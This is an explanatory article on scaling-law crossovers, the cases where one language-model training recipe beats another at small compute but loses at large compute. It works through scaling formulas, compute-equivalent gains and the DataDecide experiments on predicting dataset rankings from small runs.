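# Scaling-trend crossovers: when one AI training recipe overtakes another as compute grows

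## Training recipes, compute and scaling curves

A scaling-trend crossover occurs when one way of training a model beats another in small runs but loses to it in large ones. Crossovers matter because developers decide how to train large models by experimenting on small ones. For example, a team might plan to train a language model with 10 billion parameters on one of two datasets, A or B. It can afford only one large run, plus tests that cost a tenth as much in total, so it trains small models on both datasets and picks the dataset that gives better results. If the other dataset would have been better at full size, the team ends up with a worse model than it could have had. It will probably never find out, because it never trains a large model on the other dataset.

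Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) noted in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that developers can typically train a large model only once. The experiments before that run are also expensive. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, with only about $500 million going to the final training runs of released models. At two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, final runs took 22.6% and 12.3% of this spending. The rest covers synthetic data and unreleased models as well as small-scale tests.

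A training recipe is all the choices behind a training run except its scale. It includes the dataset, the architecture (the layout of the network), the optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the model during training) and the rules that set the hyperparameters.

### What a run costs and how developers score it

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, step by step, to make the model better at predicting text. The model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Hyperparameters are settings that developers choose, such as the learning rate (how far each step moves the parameters) and the batch size (how much text each step uses). Their best values can change with model size, so a recipe needs rules for setting them at each size.

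The usual estimate of compute comes from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. Running one token through a model with N parameters takes about 2N arithmetic operations, a multiplication and an addition for each parameter. Working out how to change the parameters takes about twice as many again. That makes 6N operations per token, and for D tokens:

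C ≈ 6ND

Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs). If the team trains its 10-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens, the target compute is 6 × 10^10 × (2 × 10^11) = 1.2 × 10^22 FLOPs. A test model with 100 million parameters and 2 billion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^18 FLOPs, one ten-thousandth as much, because both the model and the data are a hundred times smaller. The team's test budget covers a thousand runs of that size, or ten runs with 1 billion parameters.

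Developers score a training run mainly by its training loss and its benchmark accuracy. At each position in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over the text, so lower is better. With natural logarithms, a loss of 3.44 corresponds to a typical probability of about 3%, and a loss of 2.13 to about 12%. Benchmark accuracy is the share of questions in a fixed test that the model answers correctly. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, guessing yields 25%.

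Training loss is a poor guide for choosing between datasets, because one dataset may be easier to predict than the other. Measuring both models on the same held-out text only partly solves this. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, rely on evidence that models with equal loss have equal capabilities, but they warn that this does not hold when the training data change. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, instead judged datasets by accuracy on ten multiple-choice benchmarks. They trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on 25 datasets, with three random seeds each.

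A random seed sets the random elements of a training run, mainly the starting values of the parameters and the order of the data. Runs that differ only in their seeds give somewhat different results, and this variation is called run-to-run noise. Magnusson and colleagues found that its standard deviation could reach 2 percentage points of accuracy even at 1 billion parameters. A one-point lead for dataset A in a single pair of runs may therefore be due to noise alone.

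### The two standard scaling laws

A recipe's scaling curve plots the final result of each training run against the compute used, so every point is a finished run with its own budget. A learning curve follows a single run from start to finish. Learning curves can also cross. Hoffmann and colleagues saw the optimizer AdamW overtake its predecessor Adam only about 80% of the way through training. That crossing occurred at one budget, so it doesn't show which optimizer wins at another.

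A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to a scaling curve. The simpler of the two standard ones uses compute alone:

L(C) = A/C^α + E

Here L is the loss and C is the compute. E is the irreducible loss, the floor that the curve approaches, which exists because text can't be predicted perfectly. A/C^α is the reducible loss, where A sets its size and the exponent α sets how fast it shrinks as compute grows. With α = 0.18, using ten times as much compute cuts the reducible loss by about a third.

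Hoffmann and colleagues separated the effects of model size and data:

L(N,D) = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

The term A/N^α is the loss from having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the loss from training for a limited time on a limited sample of D tokens. Each term has its own coefficient (A or B) and exponent (α or β). E is again the irreducible loss. By convention, the letters A and α are used here as well as in L(C), but their values differ.

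Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, refitted this formula to 240 of Hoffmann's runs, which they reconstructed from a published chart. They obtained E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. Their fit gives the following losses for the team's three model sizes.

| Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOPs) | A/N^α | B/D^β | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
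| 100 million | 2 billion | 1.2 × 10^18 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 3.44 |
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10^20 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 2.53 |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 1.2 × 10^22 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 2.13 |

From each row to the next, compute grows a hundredfold and the reducible loss falls by a factor of about 2.3, which fits the simpler law with α close to 0.18. The two laws agree here because every row has the same number of tokens per parameter. If that ratio varied between rows, compute alone would not determine the loss.

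### Twenty tokens per parameter, and why many models get more

A fixed compute budget can train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot of text. For ten times more compute, Kaplan and colleagues recommended a model 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times more tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models and concluded that both should grow by about 3.2 times. Their estimates came to roughly 20 tokens per parameter, since known as the Chinchilla ratio after the model they trained to test their conclusion. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU and Gopher 60.0%.

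The ratio of about 20 training tokens per parameter is a rule of thumb, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes as a calibration on real training runs, not a number that follows cleanly from the fitted constants. The constants that Hoffmann's team published implied about 70 tokens per parameter. Besiroglu and colleagues traced the discrepancy to a fitting procedure that stopped too early, and their own fit gives about 20. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) reports that the main results hold under three different ways of counting parameters. The best ratio still depends on the training recipe, since other researchers have found that higher-quality data lower it.

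The Chinchilla ratio is also meant only to minimize loss for a given amount of training compute. It ignores the compute needed to run the model afterwards, which is about 2N operations per token. Suppose the team spends its 1.2 × 10^22 FLOPs on a model with 3 billion parameters and 667 billion tokens, about 220 tokens per parameter. By the refitted formula, the loss rises only from 2.13 to 2.16, and every token the model later processes takes 70% less compute. Developers call this overtraining. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, found that the case for it gets much stronger when users sample many answers to the same question, because a smaller model can make more attempts on the same budget. They worked with models below 1 billion parameters, so their forecasts for large models are extrapolations.

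Models are now typically trained on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier*, checked the reported figures for 257 models. Among dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, the median was 1,040 tokens per parameter for models with 1 to 10 billion parameters and 210 for those with 10 to 100 billion. Magnusson and colleagues used 100 throughout their experiments. A team that tests its datasets at 20 tokens per parameter and then trains its final model at 1,000 changes the ratio as well as the scale.

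### Two ways of choosing from small runs

Single-scale ranking takes less compute. The team trains models of one small size on datasets A and B, keeps everything else equal, and picks the dataset that does better. It can use all its test compute at that size, for example by training five 1-billion-parameter models per dataset, each with a different seed. The method assumes that the dataset that does better at the small scale will also do better at the target scale, though the gap between the two may grow or shrink.

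To extrapolate, the team trains models of several sizes on each dataset, fits a scaling law to each dataset's results, and compares the two predictions at the target compute. L(C) has three unknown constants, so each dataset needs runs at three or more sizes. To predict benchmark accuracy, Magnusson and colleagues add a second step, an S-shaped curve that converts loss into accuracy. Unlike single-scale ranking, extrapolation can in principle predict a reversal, because the two fitted curves can cross beyond the largest of the small runs.

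This approach requires more assumptions. The formula has to hold far outside the range of the runs used to fit it. The hyperparameters have to be about equally good at every model size, or the curve will bend for reasons unrelated to the data. Lourie and colleagues, working with models of 4 to 34 million parameters, could see no scaling law when they tried 4 hyperparameter settings per size, and they needed 256 for an accurate one. The fit must also estimate E precisely, which is hard to do from small runs because their losses are still far above it. When the same researchers repeated their fit on independent samples of 128 runs, the estimates of E varied widely.

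Measuring how often either method picks correctly requires training large models on the rejected options too. Earlier work usually trained only one large model, on the chosen data. Magnusson and colleagues trained models on all 25 datasets at their target size of 1 billion parameters, which let them calculate decision accuracy, the share of pairs in which the recipe that does better in small experiments also does better at the target size. Ranking at 150 million parameters scored about 80%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

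### Crossovers and the origin of the term

A crossover is a reversal in the order of two recipes as scale grows. It occurs where their scaling curves intersect, and the compute at that point is the crossover compute. Suppose dataset A leads at 1.2 × 10^18 FLOPs and dataset B leads at 1.2 × 10^22, each by more than run-to-run noise could explain. If the curves cross only once, the crossover compute is between those two values. A ranking made at a single scale below it will favour A, which is the wrong dataset for training above it, and running more seeds at that scale will only make the team more confident in that ranking.

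Crossovers also complicate a common measure of progress, the compute-equivalent gain. This is the number of times as much compute a baseline recipe would need to match an improved one. It passes through 1 at a crossover, so a gain measured at one scale may not apply at another.

Lechao Xiao of Google DeepMind coined the term "scaling law crossover" in September 2024, in *Rethinking Conventional Wisdom in Machine Learning*. The paper reports several examples from language models and contrasts two kinds of research. In the older kind, a researcher tried an idea on CIFAR-10, a small collection of labelled images, and moved up to ImageNet, a much larger one, if it worked. ImageNet was the full-size problem, but researchers could still train several models on it, tune each one and compare them on held-out data. Anyone who proposed a new optimizer could leave users to tune the learning rate.

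Researchers can't do that final check with large language models. Xiao gives the example of choosing whether to limit the size of the gradient, which the optimizer uses to update the parameters, to 1 or 2 in a model with 100 billion parameters. The question is minor, but answering it directly would require doing the enormous training run twice. Researchers instead have to test at larger and larger scales until they either see a crossover or feel confident enough to risk using the idea in the full run.

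Xiao also draws a contrast about overfitting, which is when a model learns its training examples too closely and does worse on new ones. Older research tried to prevent overfitting, while language models had more text than they could absorb. This part of the contrast is less secure today, as Xiao allowed it might become. Huang and colleagues describe high-quality text, not compute, as the current limit on training, and developers now often go through their best text several times. The argument that cost makes crossovers dangerous does not depend on this part of the contrast.

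Xiao also expects crossovers to be common. A recipe needs rules for changing the network's width and depth, the amount of data, the batch size, the learning rate and the weight decay (a steady pull of the parameters towards zero) as compute grows. Developers mostly set these rules by experience. Unless a recipe's rules are the best possible at every scale, another recipe can probably overtake it at some scale.

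## When two scaling curves cross

The constants in two scaling laws determine whether the curves cross, and where. Call the laws of two recipes

L₁(C) = A₁/C^α₁ + E₁ and L₂(C) = A₂/C^α₂ + E₂

If C is measured in multiples of the smallest test run's compute, then A₁ and A₂ are the two recipes' reducible losses at that run, where C = 1. Recipe 1 leads there in every worked example with these two laws.

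### Different exponents

In the simplest case, both recipes approach the same irreducible loss, E. This is a natural assumption when developers score both on the same text, because E is supposed to measure how unpredictable the text is. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) fitted E for three model designs trained on the same web text and got a value close to 1.9 each time.

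With equal irreducible losses, E cancels and the curves meet where A₁/C^α₁ = A₂/C^α₂. Solving for C gives the crossover compute:

C* = (A₂/A₁)^(1/(α₂ − α₁))

On a chart with logarithmic axes, each recipe's reducible loss is a straight line with slope −α. Two lines with different slopes meet exactly once. If the exponents are equal, the lines are parallel and never meet, because recipe 2's reducible loss is A₂/A₁ times recipe 1's at every scale. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, reach the same result when they compare two kinds of model for predicting molecules, and add that a smaller gap between the exponents delays the crossing.

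The delay can be very large. Suppose recipe 2 starts with 5% more reducible loss (A₂/A₁ = 1.05) and its exponent is larger by 0.005. It overtakes recipe 1 at 1.05^(1/0.005) = 1.05^200, or about 17,000 times the starting compute. The table applies this formula to the team from the previous section, whose smallest tests use 1.2 × 10^18 FLOPs and whose target is 10,000 times that.

| Exponent gap | Crossover, as a multiple of starting compute | Crossover compute (FLOPs) | Recipe 2's reducible loss at the target |
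|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 200,000 | 2.4 × 10^23 | 1.2% higher |
| 0.005 | 17,000 | 2.1 × 10^22 | 0.3% higher |
| 0.006 | 3,400 | 4.1 × 10^21 | 0.6% lower |

A change of 0.001 in the gap is enough to change which recipe is better at the target, so small errors in fitted exponents can misplace the crossover by a factor of ten. But the last column shows that choosing the wrong recipe raises the loss only slightly when the target is near the crossover. The increase is larger when the curves cross far below the target. With a gap of 0.02, recipe 2 overtakes at 11 times the starting compute, and its reducible loss is 13% lower by the target. If recipe 1's exponent is 0.18, recipe 1 would need about twice the target compute to match that loss.

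Gaps of this size are plausible. Zhao and Ren show that if a developer always splits compute optimally between parameters and tokens, the exponent for compute is αβ/(α + β), where α and β are the exponents for parameters and tokens. The constants that Besiroglu and colleagues fitted give 0.178. Raising β from 0.366 to 0.386, which means the recipe improves slightly faster with extra data, gives 0.183, a gain of about 0.005. Gundlach and colleagues measured exponents of 0.093 for a modern Transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, and 0.089 for one with older components. They treat this difference of 0.004 as negligible, which is reasonable for estimating efficiency over a limited range, but a gap of that size still produces a crossover in the table.

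### Different irreducible losses

Two recipes can also approach different limits. A dataset without any computer code, for instance, may leave a model poor at predicting code however large it becomes. If the exponents are equal, the crossover is at

C* = ((A₂ − A₁)/(E₁ − E₂))^(1/α)

For the curves to cross, recipe 2 must start with more reducible loss and have a lower irreducible loss. If one recipe is better on both, it leads at every scale.

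Suppose both recipes have α = 0.05 and recipe 1's loss starts 0.01 lower. If recipe 2's irreducible loss is 0.02 lower than recipe 1's, its reducible loss must start 0.03 higher. Recipe 2 overtakes once that 0.03 gap shrinks to 0.02, which takes 1.5^20 (about 3,300) times the starting compute. If recipe 2's irreducible loss is only 0.01 lower, its reducible loss starts 0.02 higher. That gap has to halve, which takes 2^20 (about one million) times the starting compute.

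Both cases start with the same lead of 0.01, so no number of repeated runs at that scale could tell them apart. The crossover point here also depends on the exponent itself, whereas with equal irreducible losses the exponents affect it only through the gap between them. With α = 0.18, the two crossovers would come at about 10 and 47 times the starting compute.

When both the exponents and the irreducible losses differ, the curves can cross twice. If recipe 2 has the larger exponent, it must be behind at very small compute, because A₂/C^α₂ grows faster than A₁/C^α₁ as C shrinks. As compute grows, recipe 2's reducible loss falls faster, and it may take the lead. At very large compute, both reducible losses are close to zero, so the recipe with the lower irreducible loss is ahead. If that is recipe 1, recipe 2 must lose any lead it gained.

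The curves can cross at most twice, because L₁ − L₂ has only one turning point. Setting its derivative to zero gives C^(α₂ − α₁) = α₂A₂/(α₁A₁), which has only one solution. When recipe 2 has the larger exponent, the difference rises to a peak and then falls. If recipe 2 also has the lower irreducible loss, the curves cross exactly once. If its irreducible loss is higher, they cross twice or not at all, except in the borderline case where they just touch.

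For example, suppose the exponents are 0.1 and 0.2, both reducible losses start at 1, and recipe 2's irreducible loss is 0.21 higher than recipe 1's.

| Multiple of starting compute | Recipe 1: loss above E₁ | Recipe 2: loss above E₁ | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.21 | Recipe 1 |
| 35 | 0.70 | 0.70 | Tie |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.46 | Recipe 2 |
| 170,000 | 0.30 | 0.30 | Tie |
| 10 million | 0.20 | 0.25 | Recipe 1 |

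A team that tested up to 1,000 times the starting compute would see recipe 2 overtake recipe 1 and pull ahead, and could easily conclude that it would stay ahead. If the irreducible losses had differed by more than 0.25, recipe 2 would never have led.

All of this applies to power laws. S-shaped curves, which are common in reinforcement learning, have further ways to cross.

### Constant, growing and shrinking gains

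The compute-equivalent gain expresses the same comparison in units of compute. Call the gain G and take recipe 1 as the baseline. With equal irreducible losses, recipe 1 at compute G·C matches recipe 2 at compute C when A₁/(G·C)^α₁ = A₂/C^α₂, which gives

G(C) = (C/C*)^((α₂ − α₁)/α₁)

With exponents of 0.18 and 0.185 and the same 5% handicap, the gain starts at 0.76 and reaches 1, where the curves cross, at 17,000 times the starting compute.

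If the exponents are equal too, C* doesn't exist and the gain is the constant (A₁/A₂)^(1/α). The fits in *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction of Weight Vectors* (2026) come close to this case. The paper compares three optimizers: the standard AdamW, which scales the update to each parameter separately; Muon, which adjusts each weight matrix's update as a whole; and a variant called MuonMD. The fits have no irreducible-loss term, and all three exponents are about 0.05. At a loss of 2.635, Muon needs 1.55 times less compute than AdamW, and MuonMD needs 2.01 times less. Because the exponent is so small, Muon's 1.55-fold saving corresponds to a coefficient A only about 2% lower.

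Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that developers who somehow knew a gain was constant across scales would need to test at only one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) assumes constant gains in its main estimates of progress. Better algorithms shift the line that relates capability to the logarithm of compute without changing its slope, so the lines can't cross. A scaling law that gives all recipes the same exponent and the same irreducible loss also rules out crossovers.

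A growing gain means that the curves diverge, which is different from crossing. Gundlach and colleagues compared the Transformer with the LSTM, an older architecture that reads text one token at a time. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. By extrapolation, the gain was about 77 at the compute levels of 2017. The fitted reducible losses are 86.2/C^0.093 for the Transformer and 39.7/C^0.067 for the LSTM, with C in FLOPs. These curves cross at about 9 × 10^12 FLOPs, but the fits only use results from 10^16 FLOPs upwards. The crossing is therefore a product of the formula and would not have affected a choice between the two architectures at a realistic scale.

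*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) calls an advance "compute-dependent" if it brings large benefits at high compute, whether it brings a small benefit or a loss at low compute. The difference between those two cases may not matter much for forecasting total progress. It does matter when a developer tests recipes at small scale, because the developer will keep a recipe that shows a small benefit and reject one that shows a loss.

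One of Xiao's examples of a crossover is mostly a divergence. It compares a constant learning rate of 2/1024 with a rate of 2 divided by the model's width. Both rules give the same rate at a width of 1,024, so the curves meet there. Below that width the results are almost the same, though the constant rate may do slightly better, and above it the curves separate steadily.

In *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), Muon's gain over AdamW shrinks as compute grows. If both recipes follow power laws with the same irreducible loss, a shrinking gain must eventually fall below 1, at which point the other recipe is better. Forethought cites a paper on data filtering that reports such a crossover, where removing poor text helps at small compute but filtering nothing is best with enough compute.

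One recipe's advantage over another can shrink without their scaling curves ever crossing. Gundlach and colleagues calculated what a developer would gain by switching from Kaplan's rule for dividing compute between parameters and tokens to Hoffmann's. They assumed that Hoffmann's fitted law was correct, so his rule could never do worse. Their formula gives a gain of about 2.6 at 10^16 FLOPs, 1 (no improvement) at 6 × 10^18 and 7 at 10^23. The curves converge until the two rules give the same model, then separate again with Hoffmann's rule still ahead. A team with results only from below 6 × 10^18 FLOPs could mistake the shrinking gain for an approaching crossover.

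When two recipes have different irreducible losses, the better recipe's loss can fall below the baseline's irreducible loss. From that point on, no amount of compute lets the baseline match it, and Gundlach and colleagues treat the gain as undefined.

### The path along which scale grows

Training compute C is about 6ND, so developers can increase it by enlarging the model (N), training on more tokens (D), or both. Their choice can determine whether two recipes' scaling curves cross.

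Suppose both recipes follow L(N,D) = A/N^0.35 + B/D^0.35 + E with the same E. Recipe 1 has A = 480 and B = 2,000, roughly the values in Besiroglu's fit. Recipe 2 makes better use of its parameters and worse use of its data, with A = 456 and B = 2,100. The two losses are equal when

(D/N)^0.35 = (2,100 − 2,000)/(480 − 456) ≈ 4.2

which means at about 59 tokens per parameter, whatever the size of the model. If the team always uses 20 tokens per parameter, recipe 1 leads at every scale and the curves never cross. At 1,000 tokens per parameter, recipe 2 leads at every scale. If the team instead keeps the model at 100 million parameters and adds tokens, the recipes cross at 3.5 × 10^18 FLOPs. With 1 billion parameters they cross at 3.5 × 10^20. A crossover compute therefore means little unless its authors also state how N and D grew.

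If the model size is fixed and only D grows, the term A/N^α stays constant and acts as part of the irreducible loss in the simpler law. Two recipes with the same E can then behave as if they had different irreducible losses.

Real optimizers can also move towards or away from a crossover depending on how the added compute is spent. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compares carefully tuned versions of AdamW and ten alternatives on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. It measures each alternative's speedup as the number of tokens AdamW needed to match it, divided by the number the alternative used. As models grew, the best speedups fell from about 1.4 to 1.1. A law fitted to 16 runs predicts that Muon will do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters and 20 tokens per parameter, though the team trained nothing that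 large. When the team held model size fixed and added data, Muon's speedup grew.

The ranking of optimizers also changed as the number of tokens per parameter grew. Muon was best at 20 to 80 tokens per parameter, but Soap and Kron overtook it at around 160. Soap still beat Muon at 320 tokens per parameter in a model with 300 million parameters. Someone who had tested only at the Chinchilla ratio, about 20 tokens per parameter, would have picked Muon for a long training run that suited Soap better.

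One recipe can overtake another even when compute stays the same. In *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam-SGD Gap*, Zhang, Islamov and colleagues (2026) kept the number of training examples fixed and varied the batch size, so larger batches meant fewer steps. They compared Adam with SGD, a simpler optimizer that doesn't scale updates separately for each parameter. In most of their tests on text, images, molecules and genomes, SGD did better with small batches and Adam with large ones. The batch size at which Adam overtook SGD varied widely and was largest for images. But Adam led at every batch size for one model of the human genome, and SGD still led at a batch size of 65,536 for one image model.

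Zhang and colleagues explain these differences by comparing mathematical bounds on how fast simplified versions of the two optimizers improve. The result depends on the ratio between two measures of how sharply the loss curves. If the ratio is above the cube root of the number of parameters, SGD has the better bound at every batch size. If it is below, larger batches steadily favour Adam, so the lead changes at most once. Because the theory only compares bounds for simplified optimizers, it is better at explaining why all three patterns can occur than at predicting where a particular crossing will be.

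The ranking of two recipes can also depend on whether they are compared at equal data or equal training time. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) compares AdamW and Muon on two small language models and two image models. With equal data, Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 paired comparisons. With equal training time, Muon still led on images, but AdamW led on language because the Muon software took up more than half of the training time. The estimate C ≈ 6ND leaves out this extra work. Better software can reduce it, which can change the ranking by time without changing the recipes' scaling curves. Wen and colleagues cite earlier work that reduced the overhead of such optimizers to below 10% per step.

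## How crossovers are measured and how often they occur across tasks

Scaling laws give the conditions under which two curves cross, but only experiments can show how often real recipes meet those conditions. For training data, the main evidence comes from DataDecide, a public suite of models released by Magnusson and colleagues. Training the suite took about 820,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100 data-centre chips.

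### The DataDecide experiment

The 25 datasets come from Dolma, C4, FineWeb, Falcon and DCLM, which are well-known public collections of mostly web text. Some are the original collections, and the team made others by removing one kind of content, such as code or Reddit posts, by keeping only the documents that a quality filter scored highly, or by mixing two collections. Three of the datasets mix Dolma and DCLM in different proportions. Many of the datasets are therefore closely related and tend to perform alike.

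The suite has 1,050 models, with 14 sizes per dataset and three seeds per size. The largest models, nominally 1 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens and used about 7 × 10^20 FLOPs each. Fixed rules set the learning rate and batch size for each model size, regardless of the dataset. The team finished all three runs per dataset at 1 billion parameters but stopped the second and third runs early at smaller sizes to save compute.

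The ten multiple-choice benchmarks include MMLU, ARC Easy and the harder ARC Challenge (school science), HellaSwag (plausible continuations of everyday scenes) and BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage). The test software computes the probability a model assigns to the text of each option, adjusts it for length, and marks the question correct if the right option scores highest. For each pair of datasets, the true winner is the dataset with the higher mean accuracy over its three 1-billion-parameter runs.

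The formula for decision accuracy counts the pairs for which the small experiments name that winner:

Decision accuracy = (1/|P|) × Σ 1[sign(ŷ_A − ŷ_B) = sign(y_A − y_B)]

The sum runs over all pairs (A, B) in the set P, where y_A and y_B are the scores at the target size, and ŷ_A and ŷ_B are the small-scale scores or the predictions made from them. The bracketed term is 1 if both differences have the same sign and 0 otherwise. Here is an invented example with four datasets.

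| Dataset | Accuracy at 150 million parameters | Accuracy at 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 50% |
| B | 41% | 48% |
| C | 39% | 47% |
| D | 36% | 43% |

Four datasets make six pairs. The small models rank five pairs correctly but reverse A and B, so decision accuracy is 5/6, or 83%. A team that picked the small-scale winner would choose B and lose two points. If the small models had reversed B and C instead, decision accuracy would still be 83%, but the team would choose A and lose nothing.

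### What the small models predicted

The 25 datasets form 300 pairs, so a decision accuracy of about 80% at 150 million parameters means that about 240 pairs were ranked correctly. A run of that size uses about 2% of a target run's compute, according to the 6ND formula. Decision accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of compute. It mattered little whether that compute was used to train a small model fully or a larger one partially.

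Predictability varied much more across benchmarks. The ranking on ARC Easy was predictable with 100,000 times less compute than the target run, and MMLU also took little compute to predict. On HellaSwag, results from the smallest models were almost useless for predicting the eventual order, and predictions improved only after compute passed a threshold. The ranking on SocialIQA, which tests reasoning about social situations, was hard to predict at every scale. On BoolQ, predictions stayed near chance until the "small" models were partly trained copies of the target models. The 80% figure applies to the average over all ten benchmarks, so predictions for a team interested in one ability could be much more or much less accurate.

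Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight versions of extrapolation, which differed in how many constants they used and whether they predicted loss before accuracy or went straight from compute to accuracy. For the same total compute, the best versions only matched single-scale ranking. Extrapolation is at a disadvantage because it splits its compute between several model sizes.

The standard three-constant version missed the true accuracy at 1 billion parameters by 3.1 percentage points on average, and the most accurate version by 2.6. Errors that shift every dataset's prediction the same way don't affect the ranking, but even small errors of other kinds can change it. Viola (2026), in *Ninety-Six Percent Correct*, re-analysed the public results and found that the 25 datasets' average scores at the target size span only 7.6 points. The version with separate terms for parameters and tokens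 missed by 65 points because every run had about the same number of tokens per parameter. The two terms therefore shrank together, and the fit could not separate them.

### Few reversals but many crossings

Magnusson and colleagues argue that because single-scale ranking can't predict a crossover, its high decision accuracy implies "relatively little crossover". This seems to conflict with their statement that the trends they observed "cross over frequently". They also write that true crossovers are difficult to distinguish from noise in the evaluations, and they do not count true crossovers or apparent ones caused by noise.

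Both statements can be true because decision accuracy compares a pair's order at only two sizes. A chart of all 14 sizes has 13 intervals in which a pair could change places, or 3,900 opportunities across 300 pairs. If two curves cross and then cross back between the two sizes compared, the chart shows two crossings, but the recipe that leads at the small size still leads at the large one.

Datasets with nearly equal scores are especially likely to do this. If the 25 average scores were evenly spaced over 7.6 points, neighbours would differ by about 0.3 points and 69 of the 300 pairs would differ by less than one point, which is more than the 60 pairs that the 150-million-parameter models got wrong. The real scores are not evenly spaced, but so many related datasets in so narrow a range must include many close pairs.

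Run-to-run noise easily reverses the order of two datasets with similar scores. The standard deviation of this noise reached 2 points on a single benchmark. If all ten benchmarks were that noisy, and their noise were independent, the standard deviation of the average score would be about 0.6 points. The table shows how often the worse dataset would score higher by chance at that noise level.

| True gap in average score | One run per dataset | Three runs per dataset | Ten runs per dataset |
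|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 points | 37% | 28% | 14% |
| 1 point | 13% | 3% | under 0.1% |
| 2 points | 1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

Noise at either model size can make two datasets appear to cross over when they don't. Suppose one dataset is truly better than another by 0.3 points at both 150 million and 1 billion parameters. With one run per dataset at the smaller size and three at the larger, the measured order would still differ between the two sizes 44% of the time. With a true gap of one point, it would differ 15% of the time. Noise can also hide a real crossover by making the measured order the same at both sizes, but where most pairs of datasets keep their order, it creates more false crossovers than it hides real ones.

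Viola's re-analysis supports this explanation. No smaller size ordered more than 89% of the pairs correctly, even though the 530-million-parameter models used about a quarter of the target compute. At least 33 pairs therefore changed their measured order over about a fourfold increase in compute. It seems unlikely that so many were true crossovers, so near-ties and noise probably explain many of these reversals. If so, they also explain a good part of the 60 reversals at 150 million parameters.

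### What 80% does and doesn't bound

Noise aside, a decision accuracy of 80% means that 60 pairs are ordered differently at 150 million and 1 billion parameters. At most 60 pairs can therefore have swapped places between those sizes and stayed swapped. This count excludes pairs that crossed and then crossed back, as well as crossings below 150 million or above 1 billion parameters. The figure also applies only to choices between datasets at one ratio of tokens to parameters.

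The gap in scale between the test and the target also matters. Compute grows about fiftyfold from 150 million to 1 billion parameters. If a team tests at one ten-thousandth of its target compute, the curves have a much wider range in which to cross.

Decision accuracy also doesn't limit how much a team can lose by following the small models. Viola points out that a ranking could put the worst of the 25 datasets first, keep the others in the right order, and get only 24 pairs wrong. Its decision accuracy would be 92%, but a team that trusted it would lose the full 7.6 points. If the best dataset ranked first and all 60 errors fell among the other 24, the team would lose nothing.

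For 4 of the 13 smaller model sizes, the dataset that performed best at that size scored within one point of the best dataset at 1 billion parameters. For the other nine, the gap was more than one point.

A team that can run a few larger tests may care more about its shortlist than about its first choice. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) defines top-k decision regret for this case. The regret is the gap in full-size performance between the best dataset overall and the best of the k datasets that ranked highest in small runs. The definition also allows for tuning the large model separately on each dataset. DataDecide instead used the same rules for every dataset, so its rankings may partly reflect which datasets suited those rules.

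High correlations are even weaker evidence that the order holds. Viola calculated a correlation of 0.977 between the scores of the 530-million-parameter models and those of the target models, across every combination of dataset and benchmark. But some benchmarks are easier than others at every model size, and that alone can produce a high correlation, even if the small models' scores don't distinguish between the datasets.

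### How to tell a crossover from noise

A crossover requires one recipe to lead at small scale and the other to lead at large scale, each by more than noise can explain. A clear lead at small scale followed by a tie at large scale isn't enough, because the gap may have closed without reversing.

*Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) reports a crossover measured directly at both model sizes. The experiments varied how many times a model went through a limited dataset. On text derived from Wikipedia, models with 35 million parameters had a lower average loss after 36 repetitions than after 24, but at 80 million parameters, 24 repetitions were better by 0.139 nats. The smaller models did best with 48 repetitions, but the larger models were never trained with that setting, so it can't show a reversal. At 80 million parameters, 24 repetitions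 beat 16 by only 0.008 nats, which is much weaker evidence about which setting is better.

The most direct way to measure noise is to repeat training runs with different random seeds. Repeats are needed at both model sizes, and halving the noise takes four times as many runs. Crossovers are difficult to count in the public DataDecide results because the repeat runs below 1 billion parameters stopped early.

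Paired comparisons, which match two models' answers question by question, remove much of the noise from the choice of questions, so fewer questions are needed for the same precision. Suppose two models each answer about half of 1,000 questions correctly, and one leads by a single point. Treating the scores as separate samples gives a standard error of 2.2 points for the difference. If exactly one model was right on only 100 of the questions, pairing the answers lowers that standard error to 1.0 point. Pairing doesn't reduce the variation between random seeds, so repeated runs are still needed.

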